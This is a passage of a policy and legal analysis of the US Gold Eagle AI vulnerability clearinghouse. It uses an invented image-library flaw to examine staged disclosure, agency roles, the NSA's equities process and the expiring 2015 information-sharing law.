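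Katie Moussouris (2026), founder of the consultancy Luta Security, is more sceptical in *Gold Eagle*. She counts two and possibly three of the four factors as specific to each organisation, and concludes that no central clearinghouse can give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency one patch order that is always right for all of them. The picread example supports this. An attacker can automate the attack on a website that opens uploads automatically, but not on a viewer that needs a clerk to open the file, so even a factor that looks like a property of the flaw can depend on the product. A central ranking is still a useful starting point, especially for a utility with no security staff, but someone has to adjust it to the local equipment.

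SSVC would be a natural choice for Gold Eagle, because SEI helped to create it and CISA based its directive on similar questions, but this is only an inference. According to Wiley Rein's alert, CISA has advised organisations to "automate prioritization wherever possible", and its acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". Neither statement covers how Gold Eagle prioritises flaws. Publishing the criteria would not expose any individual flaw, and it would let operators see why the clearinghouse considers something urgent.

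### From the maintainers to the water plant

Once the picread case is open, the coordinator has to involve more and more people while keeping the details from attackers. Coordinators usually release information in stages, so that each group learns only what it needs, when it needs it. The government has not published Gold Eagle's rules for this, so the invented case below follows ordinary disclosure practice.

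In the second week, the coordinator contacts picread's volunteers and gives them everything, including the test images and the bank's suggested patch, because they need all of it to understand the fault. The volunteers correct and test the patch but keep it out of the public code for now so that it doesn't reveal the flaw.

In the fourth week, the coordinator brings in the companies that make the scan viewer, the bank's app and the control-room screens. CERT/CC's *What should I do if a reporter is not responding* says that CERT/CC asks each affected maker for its status and an official statement. The makers need the patch and a harmless test file to check that it works, but they don't need an exploit that takes over a computer. Finding the right companies may be harder than writing to them, because the maker of the screens might not know that a supplier put picread into its product.

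By the ninth week, the makers have working updates. The coordinator then tells a few security companies how to recognise a malformed image, so their products can block it. A week later, the volunteers release the patch and the makers release their updates on the same day, along with an advisory and a CVE record that explain the flaw.

Organisations often use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely a message may be shared. A message marked red is for the named recipients only. Amber allows them to share it with people who need to know inside their organisation, and sometimes with clients who need to know. Green allows sharing among defenders generally, but not in public. "Clear" is for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse, which anyone may pass on, according to the July disclosure guide from CISA and its partner agencies. CISA gave the Gold Eagle fact sheet this label.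 The picread case might start as red, become amber when the makers join and turn clear on publication day. The labels are only instructions and don't prevent anyone from forwarding a message.

AI makes partial disclosure riskier too. An early warning might leave out the library's name and only advise hospitals to block image files from outside. That would protect some hospitals, but an attacker who saw the warning would learn where to look. Claude took twenty minutes to find its first flaw in Firefox, and a model told to examine picread's handling of image sizes might take even less time. For flaws like this, it is probably better to warn operators only shortly before the patch, unless attacks have already begun.

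The platform also has to be secure. Until it was fixed, the VINCE flaw with the 8.8 score let a logged-in user plant code in a profile, which would run on the server when someone viewed that profile. Careful staging would not have helped much if an invited participant had exploited the flaw, because the server held the cases. The VINCE-NT announcement promises better protection for sensitive data, but CISA has not publicly explained what changed.

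The water utility first hears about picread on publication day. The warning could come from CISA, the maker of the screens or WaterISAC, an organisation that shares security information among water utilities. WaterISAC would be an obvious channel, since it told its members about the programme two days after the launch, in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that such sharing could be especially valuable for smaller operators, which may be unable to find new flaws themselves.

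The utility's engineer finds the screens on the list of affected products. The screens are not connected to the internet and attackers aren't yet using the flaw, so SSVC's separate tree for operators would probably give "scheduled", which means installing the update during the next planned maintenance. That day, the engineer stops staff from loading pictures onto the screens from USB sticks. The utility installs the update four months later, while the pumps are off for other work.

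It is still unclear how much of this last step Gold Eagle would handle. Two weeks after the launch, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) asked what operators would have to promise about installing patches and how the programme would get fixes onto systems already in use. As Jamison and Wiley Rein's alert describe it, the August fact sheet mostly concerns the first few stages and does not cover either point. Unless the engineer reports back, the coordinator could close the case on publication day, four months before the plant's screens are patched.

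## Why the Treasury leads, and what CISA, the NSA and the Department of War do

Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury secretary to form the clearinghouse in consultation with other agencies but did not specify who would run it. Officials have since presented Gold Eagle as a joint effort, and no published account names a day-to-day manager. The choice of manager could affect which flaws get attention first. The Treasury looks after the financial system, CISA works with civilian operators of every kind, and the NSA both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones.

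### Who is in charge

The White House statement of 14 July lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the former Department of Defense) but doesn't name a lead agency. In their coverage of that day's press call, CyberScoop wrote that the Treasury would manage Gold Eagle with contributions from the others, and The Record wrote that the Treasury housed it. But SC Media, summarising a report by Nextgov, noted that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. These accounts can all be true, because a department can be responsible for a programme while others do the daily work.

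CISA became more prominent in August. Its fact sheet, as reported by Geller, described it as helping to run the clearinghouse, and GovCIO Media & Research described Gold Eagle as something CISA had released "in collaboration with the Treasury Department". The law firm K&L Gates lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as running it together, as does Wiley Rein's alert, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes the clearinghouse as composed of all the officials named in the order, though the order only tells the Treasury to consult them.

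Some of the confusion probably comes from the name. The White House uses "Gold Eagle" for the whole clearinghouse, while CISA's fact sheet uses it for "a software capability" that takes in and sorts reports. Most likely, the Treasury is responsible for the clearinghouse and CISA runs the software, but no agency has confirmed this. It is also unclear who decides when the Treasury and CISA disagree. For example, there might be enough engineers this week to check twenty reports from a bank or twenty from a water utility, but not both.

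### What each body contributes

The table shows each body's ordinary mission and its publicly known role in Gold Eagle. Most of the known tasks come from the order the White House published.

| Body | Ordinary mission | What it can offer | Known task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Economic policy and the security of the financial sector; one of its bureaus supervises national banks | Direct access to bank executives | Forming the clearinghouse |
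| CISA | Defending civilian federal networks and helping operators of critical infrastructure | Disclosure analysts and contacts in many industries | The reporting software and disclosure cases |
| NSA, part of the Department of War | Foreign electronic spying and the protection of classified and military systems | Intelligence on attackers, and technical specialists | Advising the Treasury; running the secret benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, and deciding which models cross its threshold |
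| Rest of the Department of War | Military defence, including its own networks | Not stated | Partner in the launch; no specific task announced |
| National Cyber Director | Advising the president and coordinating cybersecurity policy | A view across all the agencies | Advising the Treasury; presenting Gold Eagle to the press |

The NSA's role is the least clear. The order names the agency's director, but the launch statement mentions only the Department of War. The benchmark belongs to the separate scheme for early access to new models, so nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA sees flaw reports or what it does with them.

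If the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service was already attacking picread, the clearinghouse could move the flaw to the top of its list. Without that warning, CISA might not find out until a victim reported an attack. The evidence would probably be classified, though, so the clearinghouse might have to ask picread's volunteers to hurry without telling them why.

The National Cyber Director has no engineers to handle reports, but the office can settle arguments between departments. That could help stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Geller quotes Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who calls this a more "realistic win" for Gold Eagle and doubts that it can coordinate outside researchers, because they will scan whatever they like.

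Axios reported on 19 November that the office's director, Sean Cairncross, who had presented Gold Eagle in July, was leaving. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). An official from one of the departments the office is supposed to coordinate is therefore running it for now. A permanent successor will need approval from the Senate, which Democrats will control from January.

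### The case for the Treasury

The order gives no reason for choosing the Treasury. The best explanation is that the department was already dealing with the banks about Mythos, and large banks were among the first companies to use the model.

On Tuesday 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned bank chiefs to the Treasury's headquarters. They wanted to make sure that the banks understood the risks of Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) names the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners, could not attend.

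Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), he called Bessent's action "appropriate" and said the bankers were already in town for other meetings. "Summoned" therefore makes the gathering sound a little more dramatic than it was. Still, Bessent got the leaders of several very large companies into one room at short notice, which CISA would struggle to do with the thousands of utilities and hospitals it serves.

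The failure of any of the banks at the meeting could endanger the wider financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence signalled that officials were worried about the system as a whole. Regulators have more influence over banks than the government has over most operators. For example, they can require a bank to hold capital against losses from cyberattacks. Banks also have money and large security teams, which a clearinghouse without its own budget needs.

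These are good reasons to include the Treasury, but weaker ones to put it in charge. It has influence over banks, but not over the water plant or the company that makes the hospital's scan viewer. In the launch statement, Bessent promised to "safeguard our financial institutions" and mentioned no other industry. If Gold Eagle followed the Treasury's usual priorities, it might hurry the picread fix for the bank's app and leave the control-room screens until later. There is no evidence that it has done so, but the government has not published the ranking criteria that would rule it out.

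Banks may also be reluctant to report flaws in their own systems to the Treasury, because one of its bureaus may supervise them. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer's warning that such a report could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

### The case against the Treasury

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, which secures AI-written code, told Geller that Congress had already given this role to CISA. He wants the government to restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with industry instead of creating a new system.

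The law largely supports Stamos. Congress made CISA's operations centre a civilian point of contact for sharing cybersecurity information across industries, and allowed the agency to set procedures for coordinating vulnerability disclosure. But the president may still give the Treasury a similar job under the law. The stronger objection is practical, since CISA has done this work before. CyberScoop reported that in 2021 CISA worked with companies for months to find and fix products containing Log4j, a widely used library for recording what a program does. Picread would need the same kind of search.

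Moussouris bases the case on trust. Researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and also know CISA, whereas the Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Reporting is voluntary, so a researcher who doubts that the recipient will protect the details or act on them can bypass Gold Eagle.

The objection is weaker if people who report flaws deal mostly with CISA and CERT/CC, as the August fact sheet suggests, because they might never speak to anyone at the Treasury. But the Treasury could still decide how much money the work gets and which reports come first. Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Even trusted analysts can't do much about those delays unless the department in charge pays for more analysts.

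Security at the Treasury itself is another concern. In November its financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, disconnected some systems after a cyber incident and extended filing deadlines (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*). No published account connects the incident with Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle's reports are more likely to be on the VINCE platforms than on Treasury computers, so the incident is weak evidence of how safe they are.

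### CISA's lost staff and money

CISA would be in a better position to lead if it had not lost so many people. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in the latest count, which MeriTalk reported in June 2026. That is a fall of about 28%, though news reports often call it a third. According to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, nearly 1,000 people had left or lost their jobs since Trump took office.

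CISA also lost ways of working with industry. In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended a council through which the government and operators of critical infrastructure worked together. Many of its other meetings with companies stopped too, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). A clearinghouse needs these contacts to find out which water plants use picread and whom to call.

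Trump's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut more than $700 million from CISA and eliminate nearly 900 more positions, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*. If all of those positions are currently filled, the cuts would leave CISA with about 1,500 employees. Some are probably vacant, so fewer people would lose their jobs. The cuts would include staff who work with outside partners, Circuit Magazine reports.

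Congress may not agree to the White House's proposed cut to CISA's budget. Members of the House Appropriations Committee have advanced a bill that would give the agency about $400 million more than the White House requested, including $31 million for critical hires. The bill would probably still cut CISA's budget by around $300 million. By August the full House had not voted on the bill, and the Senate had not released its own version.

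The government has changed its answer to criticism of the cuts. Madhu Gottumukkala, an earlier acting director, told Congress that CISA had "the required staff" and needed a more skilled workforce, not a larger one. According to CyberScoop, Gottumukkala put the previous year's attrition at 7.5% but would not say whether the agency had studied whether it had enough staff. That figure is hard to reconcile with the loss of more than 900 employees, unless it excludes many of the people the government laid off or paid to leave.

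By June 2026 the government accepted that CISA needed to grow. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that it needed about 600 new hires, The Record reported. Even with them, it would have roughly 300 fewer people than in January 2025. Mullin planned to rebuild the workforce over about a year, but only after the Senate had confirmed a new director. But in September the acting director, Nick Andersen, said that roughly 250 people already had tentative job offers and were waiting for a start date, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

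The rest may have to wait a long time. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, a security executive at the data company Palantir, to lead CISA, which had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026). His confirmation hearing went badly. Two senators, one from each party, then said they would block any attempt to approve his nomination as part of a group, Matishak reports.

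None of these figures shows how many people handle software flaws, so the effect on Gold Eagle is hard to measure. In an August letter published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's services, since "little is known" about the effects.

CISA's condition gave an administration in a hurry reason to choose a department with a confirmed secretary and good contacts in at least one industry. But Gold Eagle still depends on CISA, which provides the reporting software and handles disclosure cases. If CISA has too few analysts, reports will be delayed no matter which department is formally in charge.

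### The NSA's two roles

The NSA has reasons both to get flaws fixed and to keep them secret. Fixing a flaw in picread would protect American hospitals. But a foreign ministry may also use picread, and an NSA team that kept the flaw secret could exploit it to read the ministry's files.

The NSA has both reported software flaws and kept them secret. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows and publicly took credit for the report. The agency had reportedly kept an earlier Windows flaw secret for more than five years. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit for that earlier flaw, and published it in April 2017. A month later criminals used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in England. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed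 it.

### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

The government makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017. It covers flaws that are newly discovered and not yet public. If an NSA analyst found the missing size check in picread, the process would run roughly like this:

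1. The NSA submits the flaw and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The process's secretariat, which is also part of the NSA, notifies the other agencies, normally within one working day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object. Those that object try to reach an agreement with the NSA.
4. If they fail, a board of officials from several agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War all have seats, as do the CIA and the Department of Justice.
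5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

The officials consider how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm an attack could do and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations. Picread's popularity is a reason both to disclose the flaw and to keep it secret, because it means more people to protect and more targets to spy on. AI should strengthen the case for disclosure, because it makes others more likely to find the same flaw.

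Outsiders can't tell how often the government chooses to disclose a flaw rather than keep it secret. It disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to an unclassified report, including ten that agencies had first reviewed in earlier years. The report did not include the number of flaws that agencies were still keeping secret.

### Are Gold Eagle's reports exempt?

The charter exempts flaws that security researchers or incident responders find and that are meant to be disclosed quickly. A researcher's ordinary report to CISA fits this description. In 2020, CISA also promised not to submit flaws to the process if it received them under a directive that requires federal civilian agencies to accept reports from the public. That promise is narrower, because the directive mainly concerns flaws in the agencies' own systems.

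Neither the order nor published accounts of the August fact sheet mention the process. If a bank's security team reports picread and CISA opens an ordinary disclosure case, the exemption probably applies. The position is less clear in other situations:

- **Gold Eagle finds the flaw itself.** Officials planned to search for flaws with Mythos. If a government engineer ran the search, the government would have discovered the flaw, which is the usual reason to submit one.
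- **The report waits.** A flaw that spends six months in a queue may no longer count as meant for "rapid" disclosure. The charter sets no number of days.
- **Another agency receives it first.** A company might give its findings to the Treasury or the NSA instead of CISA. The charter's exemption could still cover them, but CISA's promise would not.

A clear exemption would let a report go to the software's maker without a vote on keeping the flaw secret, but it would not forbid an agency from using the flaw before it is patched. In the invented picread case, about ten weeks pass between the first report and the patch. An NSA team with access to the report could exploit the flaw during that time without delaying the patch.

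There is no evidence that the NSA has done this with a Gold Eagle report. The government could reduce the suspicion by publishing a rule that agencies may use submitted flaws only to repair or defend systems, and by stating who at the NSA can see them. Until then, companies have to decide whether to trust the agencies without knowing which ones will read their reports.

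## What companies agree to, and the expiring law that protects them

Companies that send flaws to Gold Eagle rely mainly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to shield them from lawsuits and keep their reports out of public records. The press often calls this law "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA. Congress has let the law lapse twice since September 2025, and its current extension ends on 11 December 2026. It is also unclear how much of Gold Eagle's work the act covers, partly because the government has not published terms of participation.

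### What "voluntary" means for each participant

No AI developer, software maker, maintainer or operator has to join. Volunteer maintainers who consider joining have no legal department to review the terms.

The table shows what each participant could send and receive, judging by the order and CISA's description of the clearinghouse. No public document settles the questions in the last column.

| Participant | Could send | Could receive | Unsettled |
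|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Flaws its models find; access to the models | Notice of what others are scanning | How many findings it must share, and when it may publish them |
| Software maker | Flaws in its products; patches | Checked reports about its products | Whether it must patch by a deadline, and whether it may warn customers early |
| Maintainer | Flaws; patches | One merged report instead of several | Whether any help comes with the report |
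| Operator | Flaws it finds in the software it runs | Ranked warnings and fixes | Whether it must install a fix, or confirm that it has |

Promises to warn customers early could soon conflict with companies' commitments to Gold Eagle. Suppose the scan viewer's maker has promised its hospitals prompt notice of any serious flaw, then finds the fault in picread and reports it to Gold Eagle. If the clearinghouse asks it to keep the flaw secret for ten weeks, the maker must break its promise to either the hospitals or the clearinghouse.

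*White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to look for such conflicts before they join, and to consider whether they could patch faster. CISA gives federal civilian agencies three to 60 days to fix flaws, depending on severity. No published rule applies those deadlines to Gold Eagle's participants, but a water utility that stops its pumps once a year would want to confirm before joining that they don't apply.

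The 2015 sharing act sets some limits on what officials can ask. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the act does not let an agency demand information from a company, withhold threat information because the company has supplied none, or make a federal grant or contract depend on supplying it. Officials therefore could not cite the act as a reason to leave out a rural hospital that has nothing to report, though receiving one warning does not give a hospital the right to later ones.

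Participants agree in writing to the terms of Automated Indicator Sharing, an older federal programme for exchanging machine-readable warnings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Companies that send reports to Gold Eagle in bulk may have signed a similar agreement, but none is public.

### Does an unexploited flaw qualify?

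The act protects two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Indicators include more than signs of an attack. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) also includes information necessary to describe or identify a security vulnerability, which it defines as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control".

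Picread's missing size check fits this definition because it could let an attacker take over the scan viewer. The word "could" means that a flaw qualifies even if nobody has exploited it yet. It also qualifies whether a person or an AI model found it. A proof of concept probably qualifies too, because the list includes methods of exploiting a vulnerability.

One argument against this reading is that Automated Indicator Sharing defines an indicator more narrowly, as a sign that an attack is imminent or under way, or may already have succeeded. An unexploited flaw in picread would not qualify. But that definition covers only what one programme exchanges, and the legal protections depend on the wording of the act.

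The Congressional Research Service says the act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who heads a group of companies that share information about attacks, the Cyber Threat Alliance, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he still calls for an update to include threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. The missing coverage mostly concerns attacks on AI models, so it matters less for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software.

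Legal protection is less certain for false alarms. About 6% of the candidate flaws that reviewers checked for Anthropic were not real. The act's definition of an indicator includes "anomalous activity" that appears to indicate a vulnerability, so a report of a reproducible crash should qualify even if the crash turns out to be harmless. A model's mistaken guess is less likely to qualify if there was no crash. The act requires a procedure for telling senders that their information was not an indicator, but it doesn't specify whether they keep their protection. A company that submits thousands of unchecked candidates takes more legal risk than one that validates them first.

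The word "necessary" also limits what a company can safely include. A few lines of faulty code are necessary to describe the problem in picread, but the scan viewer's entire source code probably isn't.

A defensive measure is anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. One example is a network rule that blocks malformed images. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the fixes that Gold Eagle distributes also qualify. The definition excludes measures that damage other people's systems or enter them without permission. A bank could share its patch for picread, but not a program that breaks into hospitals' computers to install it.

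The act appears to cover the water plant's screens as well. It adopts the current definition of "information system", which expressly includes industrial control systems, although the Congressional Research Service writes that the act's definitions do not explicitly include operational technology.

### Removing personal data

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows identifies a particular person and that is not directly related to the threat. Suppose the scan viewer crashed while opening a patient's scan, and the file contains the patient's name and date of birth. The hospital should delete those details or make a test image that causes the same crash. If an unusually long name caused the crash, an invented name of the same length would do.

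The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company either review each indicator for personal information not directly related to a cybersecurity threat or use software that removes it. Only the software is practical for thousands of AI-generated reports. The company must also protect the indicators from unauthorised access.

Privacy was a main concern when Congress debated the law. In May 2026, before Gold Eagle began, the Congressional Research Service reported that recent inspector general reviews had not found that anyone shared personal data in violation of the law.

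### Protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims

If someone sues a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in line with the act, the court must promptly dismiss the case. The U.S. Code's definition of "private entity" includes individuals, non-profit groups and publicly owned utilities, so Picread's volunteers and a city's water utility qualify. A county-run hospital may not, because the definition mentions government bodies only when they provide utility services. The hospital could still share information lawfully, but without the same protection from lawsuits.

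This protection covers sharing information about a flaw, not harm the flaw causes. If attackers used picread to steal medical records, patients could still sue the hospital for poor security, and the hospital could sue the viewer's maker.

Companies may have less legal protection when they install a fix than when they share one. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says the act protects companies from liability for deploying defensive measures, and the Congressional Research Service describes the act in similar terms. But *Protection from liability*, in the U.S. Code, requires courts to dismiss cases only over monitoring, sharing and receiving. Another clause authorises companies to use defensive measures on their own systems "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A defendant could cite that clause, but dismissal would not be guaranteed. This could matter to a utility if a patch from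 Gold Eagle stopped its pumps and its customers sued.

The act also protects companies from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Two rival makers of scan viewers may share information about picread and help each other repair it, but they still may not fix prices, divide a market or exchange customer lists. Each maker should therefore contact its own customers to find exposed hospitals.

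These limits also affect Gold Eagle's task of deconflicting scans. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably agree on which of them examines picread first, since that helps protect everyone who uses it. But if they sell scanning services to banks, an agreement about which company serves which bank would look much more like dividing a market. The clearinghouse's involvement would not by itself make such an agreement legal.

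### Public records, privilege and regulators

Three other protections apply to information that companies give to the federal government. First, the U.S. Code requires agencies to withhold indicators and defensive measures from anyone who requests them under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to federal records. State and local public-records laws can't force their release either.

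A company also does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing information with the government. Legal privilege keeps certain communications between a company and its lawyers out of court. If a bank's lawyers commissioned a confidential report on the picread flaw, the bank would not lose the privilege just by giving the technical details to CISA. But the act does not make an ordinary engineering report privileged.

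The last protection partly addresses banks' concern about reporting to the Treasury. Federal, state and local authorities may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action, but they may use it to help write cybersecurity rules. A supervisor couldn't punish a bank for lawful conduct based on its report, but if twenty banks reported the same weakness, the supervisor could propose a rule for all of them. The act also leaves other reporting requirements in place, and it would probably not stop a supervisor from acting on a flaw found in an ordinary inspection.

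### Treasury or Homeland Security?

A company's protection from lawsuits can depend on how it reports to the government. The U.S. Code makes a process within the Department of Homeland Security the federal channel for information that arrives by email, web form or automated feed. CISA is part of that department, so a report to CISA has the best claim to protection. But CISA is not known to have confirmed that Gold Eagle or VINCE-NT is part of that process.

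Emailing the Treasury is riskier unless one of two exceptions applies. First, once a bank has reported picread through the proper channel, it may discuss the threat or develop a fix directly with another agency, including the Treasury. Second, a company may write to its own federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat.

A national bank might use the second exception to contact the Treasury bureau that supervises it. Anthropic and the water utility could not, because the Treasury does not regulate them. The bank may not qualify either, because the act defines a "threat" as an action that may harm a system, and nobody has yet taken such an action if the flaw is unexploited.

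The president can designate another agency as an additional channel after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice and an explanation. That agency could be the Treasury, but the act excludes the Department of War and the NSA. The law firms that have analysed Gold Eagle do not mention any such designation. For now, a company that wants the act's protection should send its report to CISA first, even though the Treasury officially formed the clearinghouse.

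The role of SEI, the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, raises a similar problem. K&L Gates warned in July that a report sent through a university-run platform might not count as sharing with the federal government. SEI is a federally funded research centre, not a federal agency. Such centres must be independent and generally may not compete with private companies, which K&L Gates sees as a good reason to trust SEI with confidential information.

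A bank that sent its report to SEI might still have protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims, because the act also covers sharing between private entities. The protections concerning public records, privilege and use by regulators apply only to information provided to the government, so they might not begin until SEI passed the report on. VINCE-NT has reduced this problem because CISA hosts it and receives the reports directly, but the uncertainty remains for reports that go to CERT/CC on the old platform.

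### Which agencies see a report

More of the government may also see a report sent through the official channel. The act requires Homeland Security to pass indicators to the departments of Commerce, Defense (now War), Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Even reports that arrive outside the automated feed must reach them as quickly as practicable. This sharing fits poorly with coordinated disclosure, which releases details in stages, and CISA has not publicly explained how Gold Eagle reconciles the two.

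The act limits what these agencies may do with the information. They may use it to protect systems, identify threats and vulnerabilities, respond to certain serious dangers and pursue some crimes. The permitted uses do not include breaking into a foreign ministry. A company worried that the NSA might exploit its report can therefore point to an existing legal limit.

Another clause provides that the act does not affect "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities", and the NSA could argue that this allows use beyond that limit. The act also doesn't stop the agency from exploiting the same flaw if its analysts found it independently.

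### Permission to scan and promises of secrecy

The act lets a company scan its own systems, and other parties' systems with their written consent. An AI company can therefore examine a copy of picread on its own computers, but it needs the water utility's written consent before scanning the control room. The act does not make Gold Eagle's approval a substitute for that consent.

A researcher who tests someone else's system without consent has weaker legal protection. Under a policy the Justice Department revised in May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. K&L Gates points out that the policy does not bind companies that sue researchers, does not affect state criminal laws, and could change under any administration.

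Contracts can also conflict with the act. Suppose the testing company that examined the scan viewer promised the viewer's maker that it would keep its findings secret. If it reports the flaw to CISA without permission, the maker might sue. The testing company could cite the act's clause barring lawsuits over sharing, but the maker could cite another that preserves contracts, trade secrets and intellectual property. The act does not make clear who would win. It would be safer for the original contract to allow reports to a coordinator.

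The act can also help enforce an embargo. Companies that receive an indicator must comply with any lawful restrictions the sender places on its use. If the bank sends picread's details to the viewer's maker for internal use only, the maker is legally bound by that restriction. This gives the sender more protection than a Traffic Light label alone.

### Does a warning create a duty to act?

Suppose Gold Eagle warns a hospital about picread in March, the hospital does nothing, and attackers steal patient records in April. According to the U.S. Code, the act does not create a duty to share an indicator, or to warn others or take action after receiving one. It also doesn't make anyone liable for not taking part.

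But other laws and contracts may still require the hospital to act. Patients could argue that the warning proved the hospital knew about the danger, and that ordinary negligence law required it to respond. The hospital might answer that it blocked image attachments while waiting for a safe time to install the patch, so it should keep a record of such decisions. A hospital with nobody to deal with warnings may even see receiving more of them as a legal risk.

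A voluntary programme could also gradually change what regulators expect. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists this among the questions the launch left open. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, New York's financial regulator has recommended that the companies it supervises consider whether AI means they need to find and fix flaws faster. A bank might therefore feel pressure to act quickly on a Gold Eagle warning even if it never promised to.

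In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring certain organisations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. Reporting an unexploited flaw to Gold Eagle would not satisfy that duty if someone later used the flaw in an attack.

### Two lapses and three short extensions

Congress passed the act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. On 12 November, a law ending the federal government shutdown extended the act until 30 January 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). It then lapsed for a few days until President Trump signed a spending bill on 3 February that renewed it until 30 September 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026).

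The published dates and CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) support only these two lapses, though some accounts refer to more. In *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the law firm Wiley Rein reads the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. If that is right, information that companies shared during the gaps is now protected too. But a lawyer advising a bank in October 2025 could not have known Congress would do this.

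In September 2026, another temporary spending measure extended the law for a third time, to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Gold Eagle was less than two months old when the measure appeared.

A long-term renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. Paul wants Congress to adopt an amendment that would "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech" by pressuring social media companies. He objects to efforts by the agency CISA, under President Biden, to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's leading Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the law, Roll Call reports.

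Paul may want limits on the agency without confusing it with the act, and blocking a law that many people want renewed gives him leverage. But the act covers technical information about threats and flaws, so letting it expire would not stop officials from contacting social media companies. The Trump administration also criticises the agency's past work on disinformation, yet its cyber officials have asked Congress for a simple extension.

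On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law in the annual defence bill. They argued that AI has shortened the time between finding a flaw and using it in an attack, so defenders need legal certainty to share information quickly. The House version of the bill contained the renewal, but the Senate version did not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

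Later that month, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that experts also wanted a long-term renewal. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times, criticised the GAO for not mentioning the lapses or the coming deadline.

In early December the act was still in force but was due to expire on the 11th. A bipartisan House bill dated 8 December would extend it until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). To prevent another gap, both chambers would have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it by the deadline.

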